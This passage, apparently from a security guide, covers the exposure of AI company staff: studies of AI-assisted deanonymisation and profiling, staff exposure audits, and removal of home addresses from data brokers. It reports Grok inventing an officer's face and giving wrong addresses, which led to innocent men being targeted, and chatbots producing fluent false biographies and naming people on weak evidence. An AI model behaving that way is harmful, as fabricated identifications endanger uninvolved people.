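A November 2026 study avoided this problem because the company that held the records could check the links. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to link a sample of anonymised search records to named people. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share these records with rival search engines.

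The researchers profiled 98,501 people from public sources such as conference programmes. About 40% of those picked from event programmes were speakers or authors at computing, AI or security events, which makes them a fair stand-in for AI staff. A language model compared the profiles with search records from the right region and dates and proposed links. Google then checked the links against the names on the accounts but returned only totals, so the researchers never learned which links were right.

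They submitted 1,972 names. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not confirm or reject the other 761, often because the searcher had not signed in. Among submissions with at least one record that Google could check, 5.7% were correct.

Search records are hard to attribute because the data split each person's activity into fragments of at most three searches, and because people search for things that concern somebody else. A query about a speaker's employer might come from the speaker, a colleague, a student or a journalist. A forum account with years of posts offers far more evidence, so 5.7% is not an estimate for pseudonymous accounts. The result does show that, without a strict threshold, a capable language model will propose many names on weak evidence.

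Human review raised precision but lowered recall. When a person vetted the model's suggestions, 11.3% of the checkable submissions were correct, compared with 5.2% without review. But the reviewed process identified 0.045% of its targets, compared with 0.122% for the unreviewed one. The two processes used different targets, so the comparison is rough. Still, review would make sense for someone whose mistakes have serious consequences, but not for someone who loses nothing by contacting strangers. Each correct match took about three hours of work, or €105 at average European wages.

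Real attackers could do better than this team, which bought no data, opened no accounts, contacted nobody and left out friends and relatives. A recipient could also combine the data with its own records, although its contract would forbid that. Alphabet funded the study and supplied the data but had no part in choosing the methods.

Knowing the target personally does not guarantee a correct match. d'Entremont and colleagues cite a test in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked its own staff to find people in tables from the 2021 census. The staff made 81 claims, mostly about family and friends, and 40 were correct.

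### False facts about the right person

A searcher who has found the right person can still collect false information about them. The best profiling agent built by Chen and colleagues was 93% accurate, which left about seven false facts among the roughly 96 in each profile. The same agent running on a different model, GPT-4.1, collected slightly more facts, but only 79% were correct, so each profile contained about 21 errors. In one category of information, 21% of the facts it collected with GPT-4.1 were correct.

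Most ordinary chatbots were far less reliable. GPT-4o with web search and reasoning was an exception, with 92% of its facts correct, but it found far fewer facts than the agent did. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered the best agent, but as a plain chatbot with web search and reasoning it returned about 17 facts per person, fewer than 4% of them both true and about the right person. Meta AI's research mode returned about 18, with under 1% correct. Newer models probably do better, but a casual searcher who picks a poor chatbot could easily get a fluent biography of the wrong person.

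False facts matter more when a searcher combines several. If each fact has a 93% chance of being right and errors are independent, the four facts behind a conclusion have about a 75% chance of all being right. In practice errors probably cluster, because an agent that mistakes a namesake's homepage for the target's will follow its links and collect the namesake's job, city and relatives as well.

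A false entry might list an engineer such as Nella at an address where she has never lived, or with a debt she doesn't owe. She can recognize a fraudster who mentions the debt, but the false address gives her no warning and puts the people who live there at risk.

### When the wrong person is blamed

On 7 January 2026 a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within hours, social media users were sharing fictional pictures of the officer without his mask. Users had uploaded frames of bystander video and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask, and Grok had made up a face (Tuquero 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, said that such enhancement has "a tendency to hallucinate facial details" (Brumfiel 2026, *AI images and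 internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*). The resulting picture can look sharp but be useless for identifying the person.

A name circulated with the pictures, and by the next morning many people had turned their anger on at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Users attacked his Facebook page. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly denied his appeal. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign.

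Brumfiel found that the origin of the wrong name was unclear, though people often say an AI picture produced it. The shop owner resembles the invented face, according to Tuquero, so somebody may have matched him to it, or the name may have come first and the resemblance may have made it more believable. Either way, strangers acted on the name before anyone had checked it. Users also shared photographs of the wrong women as pictures of the victim, according to FOX21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (2026).

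The officer's real identity also came out, after a crowd had blamed the wrong people. The Department of Homeland Security refused to name him, but the homeland security secretary and the vice president both mentioned that a car had dragged him the previous June. The details they gave matched a court filing that named him, and several news organisations published the name.

Searches for home addresses go wrong in a similar way. In late 2025 the technology news site Futurism asked Grok for the addresses of 33 people. According to Business Today (2025), ten answers gave the correct current home address, seven gave a former home and four gave a workplace. The other 12 gave details of other people, often as a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses. Someone who acted on these answers would have gone to a stranger's home or a former home more often than to the right one.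 When a writer for EPIC, an American privacy group, asked four rival chatbots whether they would provide someone's home address, all four refused, at least at first.

### Acting on a weak match

These error rates are not good news for a security lead, because many strangers can do harm even when most of their links are wrong. A fraudster whose links are 5% correct has to send about 20 messages to reach one real target, and a language model can write them for almost nothing. A foreign intelligence service can treat a weak match as a lead and check it, for instance by watching who leaves the office. An angry person may act on a weak match without checking it.

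Errors endanger more people, and the engineer is still at risk from the searches that succeed. Failed searches point to a namesake, a relative, a colleague with a similar background or the new tenant at an old address. These people are less protected than the engineer because they don't know that anyone is looking. If a company learns that someone has published the wrong person's details as an employee's, it may be the only party able to explain the danger to that person.

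Publicly denying a wrong match can also help a searcher, because each statement that an account or address does not belong to an employee rules out a candidate. A patient searcher can make progress by proposing names and watching which ones the company rejects.

Companies that use linkage tools on their own staff should be cautious because of the same arithmetic. Suppose an AI company with 3,000 employees wants to know who runs an anonymous account that has leaked its plans, and compares each employee's writing with the account's posts. If the tool wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, it will flag about 30 of them. If it flags the true author half the time, the chance that any particular flagged employee is the leaker is below 2%, even if the leaker does work there. A flag can justify looking for independent evidence, such as records of who opened the leaked document, but it can't justify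 an accusation.

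## How to audit what is exposed

An exposure audit is a check of what an outsider could learn about a staff member. The steps, in order, are to choose whom to cover, obtain each person's consent, set the scope, search as a stranger would, verify the findings, rate them, report them to the person, help fix them, delete the file and repeat the audit.

Suppose an AI developer has 400 staff, 30 of whom can access the model weights. The security lead must decide how to use the company's only auditor's time.

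### Choosing whom to cover

A full audit takes about four hours, which is enough time to read old posts, follow links between accounts and study photographs. A brief 20-minute audit covers only basics such as a home address, phone number and private email address.

| Plan | Full audits | Brief audits | Hours of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief audits for everyone | 0 | 400 | 133 |
| Full audits for staff who can reach the weights | 30 | 370 | 243 |
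| The same, plus ten others at particular risk | 40 | 360 | 280 |
| Full audits for everyone | 400 | 0 | 1,600 |

Full audits of all 400 staff would take one person 40 weeks, and the first results would be out of date before the last were ready. Auditing only the 30 who can reach the model weights would be much faster, but a violent stranger may not care who has that access, so the other 370 need at least a brief check. Fully auditing the 30 and briefly checking the rest would take 243 hours, or about six working weeks.

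*Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), offers a way to rank people by risk. It advises companies to score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and to record the assumptions behind each score. NPSA designed the method for insider risk, meaning harm through people with legitimate access, including accidental disclosures. The method also suits an exposure audit, because a spy who deceives or coerces an engineer can gain that engineer's access.

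Multiplying impact by likelihood can rank people in the wrong order. An unpublished engineer with access to the model weights might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, giving 5, while a famous scientist without access might score 2 and 4, giving 8. NPSA recommends that risks of very high impact go among the top priorities, which puts the engineer first. This order makes sense because nobody can take back stolen weights, and a security team is likely to think of its famous colleagues anyway. But prominence attracts threats, so the audit should start with anyone who has received one, whatever their access.

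An executive's assistant is easy to overlook, but may know the executive's home address and travel plans and may have access to the executive's email. A fraudster who can impersonate someone the assistant trusts may therefore not need to approach the executive.

An audit should cover what relatives publish about staff. NPSA's *Protect Information About You*, which advises people at high risk, lists among the dangers that friends and family unwittingly post pictures of the person or their home. Relatives have no contract with the company and have not agreed to a search, so the auditor should look only at what their public pages reveal about the employee, and offer the family a guide to checking their own accounts.

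The list of people chosen for full audits is sensitive, since 30 names would show a thief exactly who can reach the weights. Also auditing four assistants and six well-known or threatened colleagues takes another 37 hours and makes the list less revealing. The auditor does not need to know why each person is on it.

### Consent

Employees who fear the consequences of refusing cannot freely consent. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, advises in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that consent is not usually a suitable legal basis at work, because workers are likely to feel they have no choice. European data protection authorities took a similar view in a 2017 opinion, calling consent "highly unlikely to be a legal basis" unless employees can refuse without adverse consequence, according to the law firm Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on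 data processing at work* (2018).

A company in Britain or the EU should therefore ask employees' permission and also have another legal basis, usually its legitimate interests. Under the ICO's three-part test for legitimate interests, the company must have a legitimate purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and the employee's interests must not override it. Protecting staff and model weights easily meets the purpose test. Necessity is harder to show, because the company has to explain why a less intrusive check, such as one staff do themselves, would not be enough.

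The ICO also expects the company to assess the risks to staff in writing and to consult staff or their union early in the planning. If the assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead.

A company can offer the 30 the full audit as an option and require a self-check, in which employees do the searching and report only that it is done. Some security leads will want to make the full audit compulsory, since one refusal could leave a gap where it matters most. But compulsion makes consent meaningless, and a resentful employee is unlikely to change their online habits. NPSA's *My Digital Footprint* (2015) gives staff three rules for a self-check: know what their footprint looks like, shape it into something they are happy with, and monitor it regularly. CPNI, NPSA's predecessor, produced a campaign kit for employers, also called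 *My Digital Footprint*.

Self-checks keep the employer out of private matters, but people are poor judges of what a stranger would notice. Nella might not realize that a stranger could link two of her profiles because both show the same picture of her dog.

The company loses little by announcing the audit in advance. Staff may clean up their profiles first, so the audit may miss some of what a stranger would have found, but that cleanup is part of the work anyway. An unannounced audit could also count as covert monitoring, which the ICO considers unlikely to be justified outside exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct.

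### Scope

American rules for vetting people with access to secrets are a useful model for the limits of a search. *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires investigators to have a signed authorisation before they start. They may not ask for passwords, have the person log in to a private account, or send a friend request to get round privacy settings, and they may not ask somebody else to do these things for them. They normally may not keep information they come across about other people.

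The directive doesn't bind private employers, and ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016) makes clear that it permits government agencies to run such checks but doesn't require them to. An audit that follows the directive's limits will understate what a determined adversary could find, because a spy can send friend requests. A company whose auditor sent them would be deceiving its own staff.

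The company must also decide whether the auditor may buy records, as an adversary would. But buying an address creates another copy of it and gives money to the firms that sell it. In a brief audit, noting that a record is for sale is usually enough. In the 40 full audits, buying the record can be worthwhile if the employee agrees, because only the full record shows whether the address is right.

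Some subjects should stay out of the file. British law gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation. The ICO requires an employer likely to capture such information, even by accident, to identify an additional legal condition before it starts. If the auditor sees something that someone could use for blackmail, they can tell the employee in conversation and write nothing down.

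California, where many AI staff work, restricts what an auditor may ask. Under section 980 of the state's labour code (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*), an employer may not "require or request" that employees disclose their personal social media or open it in the employer's presence. The definition of social media includes e-mail and online accounts. A form with an optional box for usernames could therefore break the law. The auditor should start with a name and an employer, as a stranger would, and staff should check their privacy settings alone with a written guide. The California Legislature's *AB 1844* (2012), which created the rule, does not require the Labor Commissioner to investigate violations, so staff depend more on the company to respect it. Lawyers should advise on whether an outside auditor counts as the employer.

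### Searching

An in-house auditor knows which projects are confidential and doesn't create copies outside the company, but will keep working with colleagues whose home life they have studied. An outside auditor has no say in anyone's career, and the company can forbid them by contract to pass findings to managers. The company must still check how the auditor handles the data, because under the ICO's guidance the employer remains responsible for a contractor's work. The argument for an outside auditor is strongest for full audits, which turn up the most private material. In-house staff can do the brief ones.

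An auditor can search by hand, use an AI agent or do both. In tests by Chen and colleagues, their agent found far more facts than people did but made more mistakes. The human searchers were three doctoral students in computer science, so a professional investigator might have narrowed the gap. The best reason to use an agent is that adversaries will use them too, and a search by hand alone would show only what a stranger could have found a few years ago.

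Checking the results takes longer than collecting them. If an agent finds 96 facts about each of 40 people, checking them at half a minute each takes 32 hours. The employees can do most of this themselves, as volunteers did for Chen and colleagues. Those volunteers confirmed only 70% of the web addresses the agent listed, so somebody has to open each page before asking its owner to remove anything.

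Using an agent also sends names and findings to whoever runs the model. An AI developer can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, but then it must delete the logs.

A search that finds nothing does not prove that nothing is public. Chen and colleagues' agent refused to profile 30% of people when it ran on GPT-4o and 3% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An auditor who used only GPT-4o might have mistaken nine refusals out of 30 for evidence that little was public. Audit reports should therefore state the method and the time spent, as in "no address found in 20 minutes".

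Comparing two independent searches for the same person gives a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose one auditor finds 12 items and another finds ten, and eight are the same. The first auditor found 80% of the second's items, which suggests that about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 items exist. Together the two found 14, so about one is missing. If only four items matched, the estimate would be 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30, and the two would have found 18, leaving about 12 missing. The true total is probably higher, because items that are easy for one auditor to find are usually easy for the other. Doing this for five of the 40 people would take another 20 hours and show whether four hours per person is long enough.

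Auditors should also check the files they find for hidden data. Seven of the 49 images that one version of the agent collected still contained details such as the camera model and, in some cases, the location. Of 49 PDFs, 15 included the names of their author and the software that produced them.

### Verifying

The most common mistake in an audit is to confuse a namesake's records with the employee's. CPNI's *My Digital Footprint* (2016), a guide for people checking themselves, points out that someone with a common name is harder to find by name alone. A common name also makes it easier for an auditor to attribute a stranger's debts or address to an employee.

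Before treating a record as the employee's, the auditor should match at least two details besides the name, such as a former city and a partner's first name, from independent sources. Three people-search sites that list the same address may all have bought it from one supplier, so they count as a single source. The employee then confirms whether the record is theirs with a yes or no. The auditor should not look up the address in the personnel file, because that would put a verified address into a document that previously held only guesses.

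The auditor should discard details that belong to other people with Nella's name. But if a public site lists a wrong address as hers, the auditor should include it in her report, because somebody looking for her could go there.

### Rating and reporting

The employee can rate the findings to decide what to fix first. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate from 1 to 7 how invasive it would be for a stranger to learn various kinds of information. Health and finances scored 7.0, current and past locations (including the home address) 6.9, contact details 6.8, relationships 6.5 and professional achievements 3.1.

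These scores measure how people feel, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Daily activities fell into a category that scored 4.8, yet a stalker may need to know nothing else. An auditor should consider what each kind of adversary could do with a finding, how long it took to find, and whether it links other findings together. Nella's dog picture deserves the highest rating on that last test.

The employee should see all the results first, and the employer should get only totals unless the employee chooses to share more. A company that received everything could pay for a better lock or a removal service without having to ask, but staff would have good reason to refuse the audit. A meeting is a good way to deliver the results of a full audit, and a short private message is enough for a brief one.

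Reports should begin with what the person can change. After seeing their results, 80% of Chen and colleagues' volunteers supported the audit, but all of them felt that the information was beyond their control. Yet some of it could be removed. The researchers helped volunteers send specific erasure requests to the sites concerned, which took down the original pages and copies elsewhere. Some volunteers also stopped posting on the riskiest platforms or unlinked their accounts.

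### Fixing and deleting

The employee, or the company with the employee's written permission, then has the most dangerous items removed or changed. CPNI advises taking screenshots of unwanted posts as evidence for the removal request. Those screenshots should stay with the employee.

The audit file is the most dangerous thing the audit produces. For this company, it could contain hundreds of verified home addresses, and a thief could identify the people with access to the model weights by their longer entries. Stealing the file would save an attacker 280 hours of research.

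Nobody should combine all employees' findings in a single spreadsheet. The auditor can keep one encrypted file per person, labelled with a code, and store the list that matches codes to names elsewhere. The ICO expects employers to restrict access to people who need it and to set a retention period they can justify. Thirty days after the report is probably enough, since employees whose removals take longer can keep their own copies. Deletion must also cover e-mail attachments, backups, the auditor's browsing history and the agent's logs. If the company is involved in a lawsuit, its lawyers should first check whether it must preserve records.

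To measure progress, the company needs to keep only the date, the method, the number of people searched and the number of addresses found.

### Repeating and measuring

NPSA advises companies to review their role-based risk assessments at least once a year, and sooner after a major incident or a change in the threat. The same timetable suits audits. Employees should also be audited when they gain access to model weights and when they move home, because a new address is easiest to protect before it has spread.

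A company needs a repeatable measure to tell whether the work is helping. One good choice is the share of people whose current home address an auditor correctly names within 20 minutes, starting with only their name and employer. The auditor gives one answer per person, since a list of five possible addresses would make success too easy. In the full audits, the auditor notes whether the address turned up in the first 20 minutes, so that the figure covers all 400 people.

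The second round needs a different auditor, because the first may remember the addresses. The comparison should include only people who took part in both rounds, and wrong addresses should be counted separately. In a small group, luck could explain a small change, such as a drop from 24 of 40 addresses found in the first round to 22 in the second.

If search tools improve between audits, a before-and-after comparison can understate how much the company's help reduced exposure. Suppose the company randomly chooses 180 of the 360 people with brief audits and helps them to remove their addresses in the first six months, while the rest wait. At the start, the auditor finds 60% of the addresses in each half. Six months later, with a newer agent, the auditor finds 25% for those who had help and 66% for those still waiting. The figure for the helped group fell by 35 percentage points, but it is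 41 points lower than the waiting group's, which is the better estimate of the help's effect. Random waiting is acceptable only for the lower-risk group, and anyone who receives a threat should get help immediately.

A falling share of findable addresses is good evidence of better protection against an angry stranger, but not against an intelligence service.

### The objection that the employer is prying

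Many staff will dislike their employer looking into their private lives. In a survey commissioned by the ICO (2023), 70% of the British public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. European regulators warned employers in a 2017 opinion that a public profile is not permission to process what is on it, and that screening of employees' friends, opinions and beliefs "should not take place on a generalised basis", according to the law firm RPC's *Data Protection Working Party adopts Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*. The opinion is non-binding but influential, according to The Irish Times' *EU regulators clamp down on employer social media searches*. A 20-minute search for an address is much easier to defend than an audit of all 400 staff that covers their social lives, which would come close to the generalised screening the regulators warned against.

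The objection is right about any audit whose results reach managers. If an employer learns of an employee's pregnancy, religion or job search, and the employee later misses a promotion, they may reasonably suspect a connection. BCLP's *Watching Employers Watching Their Workers* (2023), a law firm's briefing on the ICO guidance, lists discrimination and constructive unfair dismissal claims among the matters employers should consider. The safest way for a company to avoid using such information is not to receive it.

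ODNI's directive forbids unfavourable decisions based solely on unverified information. An exposure audit needs a stricter rule because its purpose is to protect employees, not judge them. Personnel decisions should not draw on audit findings at all, even verified ones. The ICO calls the gradual spread of data to new uses "function creep". In its example, an employer records office network connections to see whether it has enough desks. The employer should not reuse those records to manage performance without a new legal basis.

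Anonymous accounts need the strictest protection. Some staff use them to criticise their employer or warn the public, so an audit that identified who runs them could be used to find whistleblowers, and sometimes to blame the wrong person. By default, auditors should not try to link staff to pseudonymous accounts. If they happen to notice a link, they should not record it or tell anyone except the employee.

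This leaves a gap, because an engineer's pseudonymous account may expose them more than anything else. Employees can fill this gap by testing their own accounts, or by asking the outside auditor for a test whose result goes only to them. The employer should not learn who asked, since the request alone reveals that an account exists.

Leak investigations have to stay entirely separate from the audit. California allows an employer to ask for personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, but only for use in that investigation. Leak investigators should have no access to the audit, and the auditor's contract should forbid helping them. The consent form should list any exceptions, such as a credible plan to hurt somebody, so that staff know about them before they agree.

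## How to remove home addresses and other personal records

A home address is usually the finding in an exposure audit that a violent stranger needs most, and its exposure can often still be reduced. The work has a fixed order: stop new leaks, take down commercial listings, ask official registers to hide the address, then check whether the listings have come back. People-search sites keep rebuilding their profiles from new records, so an engineer who deletes profiles before stopping the leaks will have to delete them again.

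### Where the addresses come from

Many home addresses come from official records, such as property and company registers, voter rolls, and court files. Files on divorces, debts and lawsuits often contain the parties' addresses. Staff tend to forget that political donations can also reveal where they live. American campaign finance reports list the mailing address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives a federal candidate more than $200 in an election cycle, which can put an AI company's name next to a home address.

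People who rent their homes and don't own a company still leave commercial records. According to The Star's *What are 'people search' websites* (2025), ordering something online, joining a rewards programme or even buying a pizza generates data that companies can sell.

Suppose Nella Brandvold moves house and gives a furniture shop her new address and her old phone number. The shop sells its customer list to a data broker, which already has the number under her name and adds the new address. A people-search site then buys the updated record. If the site deleted Nella's profile last month without recording her request, it will treat her as a new person and publish another profile. To prevent this, the site has to keep a suppression list, a record of people it must not list again.

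### The Minnesota shootings

The best-documented link between people-search sites and an attack comes from Minnesota. On 14 June 2025 Vance Boelter, dressed as a police officer, killed the state lawmaker Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home and wounded another lawmaker, John Hoffman, and his wife at theirs. He also drove to the homes of two more lawmakers, but one was out and a police officer intercepted him outside the other's house, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Vance Boelter pleads guilty, will serve life in prison*. He admitted federal murder and stalking charges in June 2026, and a judge sentenced him the next month to two life terms plus 40 years, WTOP News' *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026) reports.

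According to the criminal complaint, as reported by Newstalk ZB, notebooks in his car listed 11 people-search sites and the names of more than 45 officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. An FBI affidavit quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, lists identifying such sites as part of his preparations. Gizmodo reports that he had also written that "most property records in America are public".

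These documents prove only that he listed the sites, not that he used them. Gizmodo reported that he got the addresses from data brokers, but The Minnesota Star Tribune found it unclear whether he had used the people-search sites or official public pages. Removing the commercial listings might therefore not have protected Hortman. Removal would probably do more for an engineer who rents, because official records often include politicians' addresses but seldom tenants'. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, who has pleaded not guilty, also allegedly carried a list of addresses.

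### Stopping new leaks

The easiest fix is for staff to stop giving shops and apps their home address. They can use a post office box, a parcel locker or, if the employer agrees, the office, along with a phone number and email address that they use for nothing else. If they use a different email alias for each shop, they can tell which one passed their data on. Banks, insurers, tax offices and the employer still need the true address, and giving a false one on an official form can be a crime.

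Moving house is the best time to start removing a home address from records. In the United States, a permanent change-of-address order with the Postal Service lets companies that hold the old address obtain the new one. Staff can avoid this by individually notifying the senders they want to hear from instead of filing an order.

Buyers who want to keep their names out of property records have to act before the purchase. A deed recorded in Nella's name stays in the public record even if she later transfers the house to a trust, and the transfer record links her to the trust. A lawyer can advise her beforehand on buying through a trust or company, whose name should not contain hers. This costs money and may complicate the mortgage, so it makes most sense for someone who has received threats.

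### Removing commercial listings

An engineer can ask each people-search site to delete her profile or pay a service to send the requests. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* (2024) compared the two methods on 13 popular sites from May to September 2023, with 32 volunteers in California and New York. Seven services handled four volunteers each, and the testers sent requests by hand for the other four.

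| Method | Yearly price (July 2024) | Profiles gone within a week | Profiles gone within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by hand | $0 | 70% | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 52% | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 59% | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 38% | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 16% | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 13% | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 2% | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 0% | 4% |
| All seven services | | 26% | 35% |

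Price did not reliably predict results. EasyOptOuts would have cost a company with 400 staff about $8,000 a year and Optery nearly $100,000, but they removed almost the same share of profiles. With only four people per method, the gaps between 65%, 68% and 70% could easily be luck, but the gap between 65% and 4% is harder to explain that way.

The share of profiles removed overstates how well every method protected people, because a stranger needs only one profile. The volunteers started with about 12 profiles each, and at every check each of them still appeared on at least one site. If each profile had a separate 70% chance of removal, only about one person in 70 would lose all 12, and even at 95% only about half would. In practice, it is harder for everyone to get profiles removed from some sites than from others. After four months, the share removed ranged from 16% to 66% depending on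 the site, so staff who pay for a service should save their own effort for the sites where it fails.

Consumer Reports excluded people with very common surnames, who might get worse results than its volunteers did. It also gave the services little more than a name, an address and a date of birth, and ignored their follow-up questions, so a diligent subscriber might do better.

A newer study, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), tested four services that remove personally identifiable information (PII) for 30 days on 71 people in the United States. On average, the services got 48.2% of the records they found removed. That figure relies on the services' own status reports and counts "not found" as a success, so it may include records that never existed. When 25 participants looked through their records, they recognised 41.1% as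 their own, identified 30.7% as somebody else's and could not tell about the rest. A service can therefore delete a namesake's record, report success and leave the engineer's address online, so she should open the records herself.

Coverage varies too. Ten services together covered 1,759 brokers, but only ten brokers appeared on every service's list. Subscribing to several services would reach more brokers, but each service needs a name, an email address and at least a city, and those with longer lists tend to ask for more. The study by He and colleagues also notes that the chief executive of one service, Onerep, had ties to people-search sites. Consumer Reports pointed out that DeleteMe's privacy policy allowed it to pass on customers' data in a sale or bankruptcy.

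A bulk subscription to a data-removal service would give the service a list of an AI developer's staff and their home addresses. The company can avoid this by reimbursing staff who subscribe privately.

### California's single deletion request

Staff who live in California should start with the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which is free and takes less than ten minutes to use. The 2023 Delete Act created the platform, which opened in January 2026. One request reaches more than 600 data brokers, and over 325,000 people had signed up by July, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) by CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER* reports that brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August and complete a first full round by 29 October.

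The platform hashes a person's details before sending them to brokers, converting each entry into a string of characters that looks random but is always the same for the same entry. Each broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical strings, comparing email addresses, phone numbers, advertising identifiers from phones, or a combination of name, date of birth and ZIP code. An old ZIP code or a misspelt name produces a different string, so the broker finds no match. Staff should therefore fill in every optional field and not read "record not found" as proof that the broker holds nothing about them.

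A broker that finds a single match must delete that person's data and any more it acquires later. This continuing duty is the main advantage over a manual request. If several people share an identifier, such as a family phone number, the broker may keep the data but must stop selling it.

The exemptions matter most to homeowners. Brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, so a broker may be able to keep an address it got from a deed even if it must delete the same address when it came from a shop's customer list. The platform also doesn't cover information that a person gave directly to a business, and it only reaches brokers that register. In the 2024 data that He and colleagues collected, 71.7% of the brokers that removal services covered were on no state register,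 though some may not have been legally required to register. A removal service is still useful for unregistered brokers.

A strong privacy law does not guarantee that brokers will remove records. In the Consumer Reports test, 36% of Californians' profiles disappeared, compared with 43% of New Yorkers', although Californians already had a legal right to opt out and New York had no state privacy law. The platform puts much heavier duties on brokers, but their first independent audits would not be due until November 2028 under rules proposed in November 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. Until then, users depend mostly on the brokers' own status reports.

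A broker that fails to process requests faces a penalty of $200 per record per day, according to Troutman Amin's *DROP What You're Doing And Read About DROP* (2026), another law firm's briefing. The briefing puts the number of records in the platform at about 500,000, so a broker that ignored all of them could owe about $100 million per day.

California is also tightening its rules. According to Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026), from January 2027 brokers must collect and process deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45, and people will be able to ask ordinary businesses to delete information bought from others as well as information they supplied themselves. Government lawyers will be able to sue on behalf of elected officials and judges whose data brokers fail to delete. AI engineers have the same right to deletion, but government lawyers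 won't be able to sue for them under this power.

### New Jersey's Daniel's Law

New Jersey gives stronger protection to a much smaller group. In 2020 a lawyer went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the killer had found her address through people-search sites. Daniel's Law now lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families tell a business to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) explains that a business that does not comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 per violation. An AI engineer is covered only if an immediate family member holds one of those jobs.

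Courts may yet strike down the law. Atlas, a company that helps covered people send removal notices, took over the claims of more than 19,000 of them and sued dozens of brokers and other firms. The firms argue that the law violates free speech. A federal judge upheld it in 2024 by interpreting it to punish only negligence, and said it would probably be unconstitutional otherwise. In August 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the law does not require negligence, so a firm that misses the deadline must pay even if it took reasonable care.

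That made cases easier to win but undercut the reasoning that had saved the law. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, must now decide whether the law is constitutional. In September it refused to pause the cases in the meantime (Baranauckas, 2026, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). In October a different appeals court struck down West Virginia's version, which let officials sue without first asking for removal. New Jersey's law requires that request, which gives it a better chance of being upheld. Anyone who proposes a similar law for AI staff will face the same free-speech objection.

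### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart protect people whatever their job. An engineer in Paris or London can ask a company to erase her personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for journalism or to meet a legal obligation, but it must always stop using the data for direct marketing if she objects. She can also ask a search engine to drop a result that appears under her name, although the page stays online.

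These rights are more limited for official registers. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a former company director in Italy had no general right to have his details removed from the company register.

An engineer who has moved from San Francisco to London may have trouble getting her records removed from American sites. She can no longer use California's platform, which is for residents, and the sites may ignore a request based on British law. Staff who are about to leave California should file a request through the platform first and keep paying for a removal service for a while after the move.

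### Official registers

Company directors in Britain can keep their home address private without showing that they are in danger. Companies House, the government body that runs the public company register, publishes a service address for each director, which can be an office, and doesn't publish the home address. Directors whose older filings show their home address can apply to have it hidden. Since January 2025 this has included a home that was formerly the company's registered office. The current registered office stays public, so anyone running a small company from home needs to change the registered office before applying. A director at serious risk of violence because of the company's work can also stop Companies House from giving their home address to credit reference agencies.

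British voters can opt out of the open register, the version of the electoral roll that anyone can buy. Property records are harder to hide, but the public normally can't search them by the owner's name.

In the United States, the rules depend on the state. A founder can often give a registered agent's address when setting up a company, and a party to a lawsuit can ask to use a lawyer's address. California limits the use of its voter file to purposes such as elections, research and journalism, and a court can make a voter's address confidential if their life is in danger. Most states also run address confidentiality programmes, which give a substitute address to people such as victims of stalking or domestic violence. An engineer who has been stalked may qualify, but working for an AI company is not enough.

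| Legal tool | Does it cover an ordinary AI engineer? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's Delete Act | Yes, if resident in California | Public records and unregistered brokers |
| Daniel's Law, New Jersey | No, only judges, prosecutors, police and their immediate families | Pending challenge in federal court |
| Erasure rights in the EU and UK | Yes | Official registers and uncooperative foreign sites |
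| UK rules on directors' addresses | Yes, if a company director | Current registered office |
| US address confidentiality programmes | Only after stalking or similar abuse, in most states | Records made before joining |

### Checking for relisting

Consumer Reports warns that profiles sometimes reappear weeks or months after deletion. Its test did not measure how often, because the testers stopped checking a profile once it was gone. Someone who worked on the test wrote on the Privacy Guides forum that profiles do come back, but that most stayed deleted for the few months the team looked at.

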